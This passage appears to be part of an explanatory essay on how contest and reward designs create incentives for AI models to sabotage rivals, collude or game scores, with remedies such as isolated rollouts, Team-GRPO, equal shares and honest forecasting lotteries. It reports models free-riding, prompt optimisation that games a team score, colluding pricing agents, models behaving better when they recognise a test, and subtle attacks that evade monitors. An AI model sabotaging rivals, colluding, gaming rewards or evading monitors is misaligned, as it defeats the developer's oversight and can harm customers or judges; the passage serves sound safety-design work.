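Suppose a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma sometimes gets the chance to make its opponent lose 100 points, secretly and without losing any points itself. In an ordinary tournament, where everyone plays everyone, this can only improve the player's rank. It would even be worth giving up a few points to do it. In the two-group tournament, the opponent is ranked separately, so the player gains nothing from the opponent's loss.

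The organiser learns less about each strategy. With 40 entrants split evenly into two groups, each meets the 20 in the other group instead of all 39 opponents (Oesterheld gives 19 rather than 20). If the main uncertainty is which opponents a strategy happens to face, the typical error in its average score rises by about 40%. The tournament also produces two winners, whose scores are hard to compare when the groups are small.

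Publishing the results can bring back the incentive to sabotage. Outsiders who have the strategies can run an ordinary tournament themselves and publish a single ranking, and those who have only the scores can declare the higher-scoring of the two group winners the real champion. Oesterheld considers publishing each score relative to the best in its group, but a strategy that appears in both groups, such as one that always defects, would let readers compare scores across the groups. Publishing only the ranks would prevent this, but readers could not tell a close second place from a distant one, and contestants would have more reason to take risks to come first.

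In AI training, a developer could divide a population of models in the same way and copy the best models within each group. Pooling the two groups before choosing which models to copy would restore the incentive to sabotage. The models must also forget earlier matches, since otherwise a model in A could provoke an opponent in B into treating its next opponent from A badly. The design removes only the gain in rank from lowering an opponent's score, so a model that earns more points by exploiting its opponent will still do so.

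Conferences can apply the same idea to peer review by never assigning reviewers papers that compete with their own. Oesterheld notes that each reviewer reads only a few papers anyway, so this loses less information than splitting a tournament does. But if only papers in the same area compete, the reviewers may know less about the subject.

It would also suit evaluations in which models mark one another. Twelve models could form two groups of six, with each model marking only the other group's answers. A model that marked an answer 1 instead of 8 would then not improve its own ranking. But each answer would receive six marks instead of eleven, so such a mark would lower its average by 1.2 points instead of 0.6.

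### More rivals

Konrad's argument that sabotage declines as the number of competitors grows also applies to AI training, but a larger group doesn't fix GRPO when rewards depend on the group. As the group grows, the weight on an answer's effect on the other answers approaches zero, but the correct weight is +1.

| Answers per group | Weight on the effect on others | Share of a pairwise diversity bonus that survives |
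|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0% |
| 4 | −0.33 | 33% |
| 8 | −0.14 | 43% |
| 64 | −0.02 | 49% |
| Correct gradient | +1 | 100% |

Increasing the group size from 8 answers to 64 requires eight times as many rollouts and recovers only another 6% of the bonus. Gao and colleagues show that if the bonus depends on three answers at a time, less than a third of it remains in a group of any size. Team-GRPO corrects the weight even in groups of two, so it is a better use of computation.

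In a shared environment, a larger population weakens the incentive to attack a single rival, but not the incentive to attack a server that all the rivals use.

### Absolute standards

Macé and colleagues recommend selecting models on absolute performance. This removes any reason to harm a rival to look better by comparison, but the score then includes the luck that a comparison would have cancelled out.

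Suppose task difficulty varies a model's result with a standard deviation of 30 points, and private luck varies it with a standard deviation of 10, as with Ruth's sales. If a developer tests two models on different random tasks, the difference between their results has a variance of 2 × (900 + 100), or 2,000. If both models attempt the same task, difficulty cancels out and the variance is 2 × 100, or 200. The developer would therefore need to test each model on ten times as many tasks to get an equally precise comparison when the models attempt different tasks.

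This drawback is easy to avoid when the models don't need to interact. The developer can give each model the same tasks in a separate environment and keep the one with the higher average score. The final choice is still a comparison, but neither model can affect the other's result.

In a shared market, a model's own profit depends on what its rivals do. Rewarding that profit gives the model no reason to damage a rival at a loss to itself, but the model can still gain by taking the rival's customers. If the developer wants to prevent harm that raises the model's own profit, the reward has to include the rivals' results.

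### Team rewards and equal pay

If a firm pays everyone for the team's result, Ruth gains when Karim does well. But she may still sabotage him if the firm can later change how it splits the pay. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2008) analyses this case. In its model, the owner of a firm sees only whether a joint project succeeds. The project's chance of success is the sum of what two workers contribute, and each worker can make contributing easier or harder for the other.

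Each worker helps the other as much as possible if the owner fixes the bonuses first, but sabotages the other as much as possible if the owner sets them afterwards, because the owner will then shift bonus money to whichever worker can contribute with less effort. A promise of equal bonuses restores the incentive to help, even if the owner decides later how large the bonuses will be.

In the example below, success is worth $900 to the owner. Contributing a probability *p* costs a worker $312.50 × *p*³, and hindering a colleague raises that colleague's cost by half.

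| | Chance of success | Ruth's bonus for success | Ruth's expected gain | Owner's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody hinders anyone | 80% | $150 | $100 | $480 |
| Ruth hinders Karim, owner adjusts the split | 73% | $180 | $105 | $438 |
| Each hinders the other, owner adjusts the split | 65% | $150 | $82 | $392 |
| Ruth hinders Karim, equal bonuses | 73% | $150 | $89 | $436 |

Ruth gains $5 from hindering Karim if the owner can adjust the split, but loses $11 if the owner has promised equal bonuses. When workers differ in ability, equal pay prevents the owner from offering more to the worker who would contribute at the lowest cost. Bose and colleagues proved that the promise still raises the owner's profit whenever the two workers' ranges of possible costs overlap.

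A developer who runs a team of models might give more tasks, or a larger share of the reward, to whichever model has been most productive. If training credits a model for this later gain, it rewards the model for making its teammates less productive. The developer can remove that incentive by fixing equal shares in advance.

The usual objection to team pay is that workers free-ride, because each bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only part of the benefit. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether language models respond to this incentive. In one experiment, a model could either answer its own question for 0.35 points or pay a fee to look up a hidden danger in its partner's task. The look-up enabled the team to succeed, which was worth 1 point in total. The model therefore scored more by helping only if its share of that point exceeded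 0.35 plus the fee. With a half share, it scored more by helping at fees below 0.15, although the team gained at any fee below 0.65.

GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was slightly too small to make helping worthwhile, and always helped when its share was slightly larger than that required. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched close to the predicted point. Claude Fable 5 helped in 98% of the cases where helping left it worse off, although it understood the payoffs. It was less generous in the full game, which had no scripted partners. There it looked up the danger only 56% of the time when this was free, and 6% of the time when the fee was 0.15.

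Some models in the experiment free-rode when told to consider their own share. They were responding to payoffs described to them, however, so the experiment does not show what they would learn from a team reward.

Free-riding should be a smaller problem in training than in a firm, because a developer can give every model the full team reward, while a firm can't pay every worker the full value of the team's success. In Malenfant's game, each model would then have a share of 1 and would gain from helping whenever the fee is below 0.65.

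A team reward still makes it hard to tell which model deserves the credit. If luck affects each of ten teammates independently, the variance of their total result is ten times that of one model's result. Detecting the effect of one model's behaviour then takes about ten times as many rollouts. A difference reward can reduce this noise by crediting each model only with what it added.

Models can also reach a high team score without cooperating. Malenfant used an automated method to rewrite Muse Spark 1.1's instructions to raise its score in the game. Its team success rose from 22% to 100%, but its use of look-ups fell from 51% to 0.3%. The dangerous option had always had the highest advertised value, and the new instructions relied on this pattern. When Malenfant changed the pattern, success fell to 12.5% in one version and to zero in another. Malenfant's alternative method replays matched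 games with and without a look-up and rewards the difference. The models it produced kept using look-ups in every version.

Team rewards also require a change to the baseline. If every answer in a GRPO group receives the same shared reward, subtracting the group's average leaves an advantage of zero, as Gao and colleagues point out, so the model learns nothing. The developer has to compare whole teams with one another or use a method such as Team-GRPO. Comparing teams is safe only if they can't interfere with one another. Otherwise, each team gains by sabotaging the rest.

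### Penalties, secrecy and the choice of contestants

Heavier penalties deter sabotage, and the judo evidence suggests that lighter ones encourage it. In many contests, the heaviest penalty available is to take away the prize. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite Curry and Mongrain's model of cheating, in which passing the forfeited prize to another contestant helps deter it. Anyone who cheats then also risks missing out on a prize forfeited by a disqualified rival.

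Penalties can work in training if they are part of the reward. In the example with a live rival and a *b* of 1, the attack raises the model's score from 10 to 22. For attacking to lower the model's expected score, the penalty has to exceed 40 points if a monitor catches 30% of attacks, and 400 points if it catches 3%.

A penalty applies only to the attacks the monitor detects. If the monitor always catches obvious attacks but rarely catches subtle ones, training makes the obvious attacks rarer and may make the subtle ones more common. Lazear suggested physically separating workers to make it harder for them to interfere with one another. A developer can separate models far more thoroughly, by giving each rollout its own files and servers. Isolation prevents both kinds of attack, so it is better to isolate the models where possible and use penalties to deter any sabotage that is still possible.

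In laboratory experiments, the threat of retaliation also deters sabotage if victims can identify the culprit. But retaliation can provoke further retaliation, and a developer who relied on it would be training models to harm one another.

Hiding the standings makes it harder for people to target a leader. It is less useful in training, because a model can learn an attack without knowing who is ahead. It is more promising for agents that already plan their moves, though they may infer from past results who is strong. Adding new contestants from time to time, as Chowdhury and Gürtler suggest for repeated contests, makes such guesses less reliable.

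An organiser could also admit only contestants who are reluctant to sabotage others. Employers find such people hard to identify, and an envious applicant has no reason to admit it. Developers can test a model by giving it hundreds of staged opportunities to harm a rival before it enters a contest. They need to repeat the test as training continues because each update can change the model. A model that recognises the test may also behave better in it than elsewhere.

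### Contests that reward honest forecasts

The lottery that Witkowski and colleagues propose for forecasting contests removes the incentive to exaggerate. With *n* forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each forecaster's chance of winning the prize is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

As in Kilgour and Gerchak's payment scheme, a forecaster can't change the others' average, so honesty is her best strategy.

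In the earlier example, one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8, and her only rival reports 0.9. The table shows her estimate of her chance of winning.

| Her report | Prize for the highest score | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (honest) | 20% | 50.5% |
| 0.95 (exaggerated) | 80% | 49.4% |

The lottery subtracts the others' scores rather than dividing each score by the total of all the scores. Division would also produce chances that add up to 1, but the total depends on whether the event happens, so forecasters could gain by shading their reports towards the less likely outcome.

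Keeping forecasters honest makes the rule less accurate at choosing the winner. With *n* forecasters, none can have more than a 2/*n* chance of winning, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 would win at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, no honest rule for two forecasters and one event can do better without sometimes favouring the less accurate forecaster.

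The version with one lottery per event solves this problem if there are enough independent events. If two forecasters average 0.9 and 0.8 points per event, the better one has a 55% chance of winning each lottery. She needs about 270 events to have a 95% chance of winning the most lotteries and therefore the prize.

A developer who trains forecasting models rarely needs such a lottery, because the developer can reward each model with its own proper score instead of awarding a single prize. The lottery is useful when the developer keeps only one model, or when people enter their models in a public contest. It doesn't prevent sabotage, so the organiser still has to stop contestants from misleading one another before they report their forecasts.

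### Collusion

Contestants can also defeat a comparison by cooperating. If Ruth and Karim agree to make no extra sales, each still wins half the time and earns $1,000 on average, and each saves $100 worth of effort. The firm loses 40 sales. Fleckinger and colleagues explain that relative pay puts workers in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off slacking but each is tempted to break the agreement. Workers who can watch each other, or who expect to work together for a long time, are better able to keep such an agreement, so the firm may do better to reward them as a team.

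Two models scored only against each other have less to gain from such an agreement. Each model's score is its result minus the other's, so the two scores always add up to zero. Slacking doesn't spare models any unpleasant effort, so they can't both benefit unless the reward also includes something like a penalty for long answers.

If each model's score instead subtracts only half of the rival's result, the two scores add up to half of the combined results, so both models can gain by cooperating. This is good if the results are useful to the developer, but bad if the models can raise them by harming customers or misleading a judge. For example, two debaters who shared a bonus for convincing the judge would have a reason to agree on a persuasive falsehood. Macé and colleagues want to replace zero-sum games in training where possible, except in methods such as debate that depend on opposition.

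The two-group tournament has a similar weakness. A player's rank doesn't depend on its opponent's points, so two opponents can help each other without lowering their own ranks.

The choice of training partner can also lead models towards collusion. In the pricing experiments in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, each trained model later competed against a copy of itself.

| Rival during training | Profit against a copy, relative to the competitive level | Copy's response to a 10% price cut |
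|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | About the same | None |
| A rival that copied its last price | 1.50 times | None, so the cut paid |
| A rival that often undercut it | 1.49 times | Matched it fully, so the cut lost money |

The last two models earned nearly the same profits, but only the one trained against an undercutting rival discouraged cheating. These figures come from the first training run, however, and only four of nine runs produced copies that made a 10% price cut unprofitable.

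The remedy depends on whether the other agents match a price cut. If they don't respond, a new rival could profit by undercutting them, which would put pressure on the high prices, but undercutting is less attractive if they match the cut. Prices and profits can't show which case applies, so the researchers copied a running market, forced one agent to cut its price in the copy and compared the other agent's response with its behaviour in the original. Developers could use the same test on any group of agents they suspect of colluding.

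*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) also tested ways to make collusion harder. It measured prices on an index where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. Under one set of instructions, the agents reached 0.57. Warning them about monitoring reduced this to 0.24, and changing their payoffs reduced it to 0.08. Penalties therefore seem to work better when they affect the agents' payoffs than when the agents only read about them.

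Mixing different kinds of agents also helps reduce collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a patient agent with one that maximised only its immediate profit, and prices rose less than between similar agents. Uneven contests also tend to produce less sabotage, so mixing agents may reduce both collusion and sabotage. But when one contestant is much stronger than the other, the result reveals little about either.

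Secrecy is a harder remedy to judge. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), some groups of agents charged close to monopoly prices, while others competed. The competitive groups could see their rivals' prices and received summaries of past prices. Hiding information about rivals might therefore protect a leader from sabotage, but in some markets it might also remove something that was keeping prices down.

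### Remedies by objective

| Objective | Weak point | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the best model from a shared environment | Harming rivals improves a model's rank | Test models separately, or rank them only against models they never meet |
| Speedup over a reference program | The model can slow the reference | Run a frozen reference where the model can't reach it |
| Improvement on the model's own first attempt | A bad start raises the score | Credit the first attempt only with its own result |
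| GRPO with ordinary rewards | Rollouts can interfere if they share files or servers | Give each rollout its own workspace and services |
| GRPO with group-dependent rewards | Lowering the other answers' rewards helps an answer | Use Team-GRPO |
| Regret measured from a later state | Damage lowers the best achievable result | Measure regret from the start |
| Preference training on stored pairs | Both answers can become less likely, although no rival suffers | Also reward the preferred answer's own probability |
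| Debate | A debater can gain by discrediting a sound argument | Make critics commit to claims that the judge can check, and keep the debaters' rewards opposed |
| Models that mark one another | Low marks hurt competitors | Have each model mark only answers it doesn't compete with |
| Team reward | Credit is noisy, and members may collude against outsiders | Reward each member's contribution, and test for collusion |
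| Forecasting for a single prize | Exaggeration raises the chance of winning | Reward each forecaster's proper score, or hold a lottery if there must be one winner |
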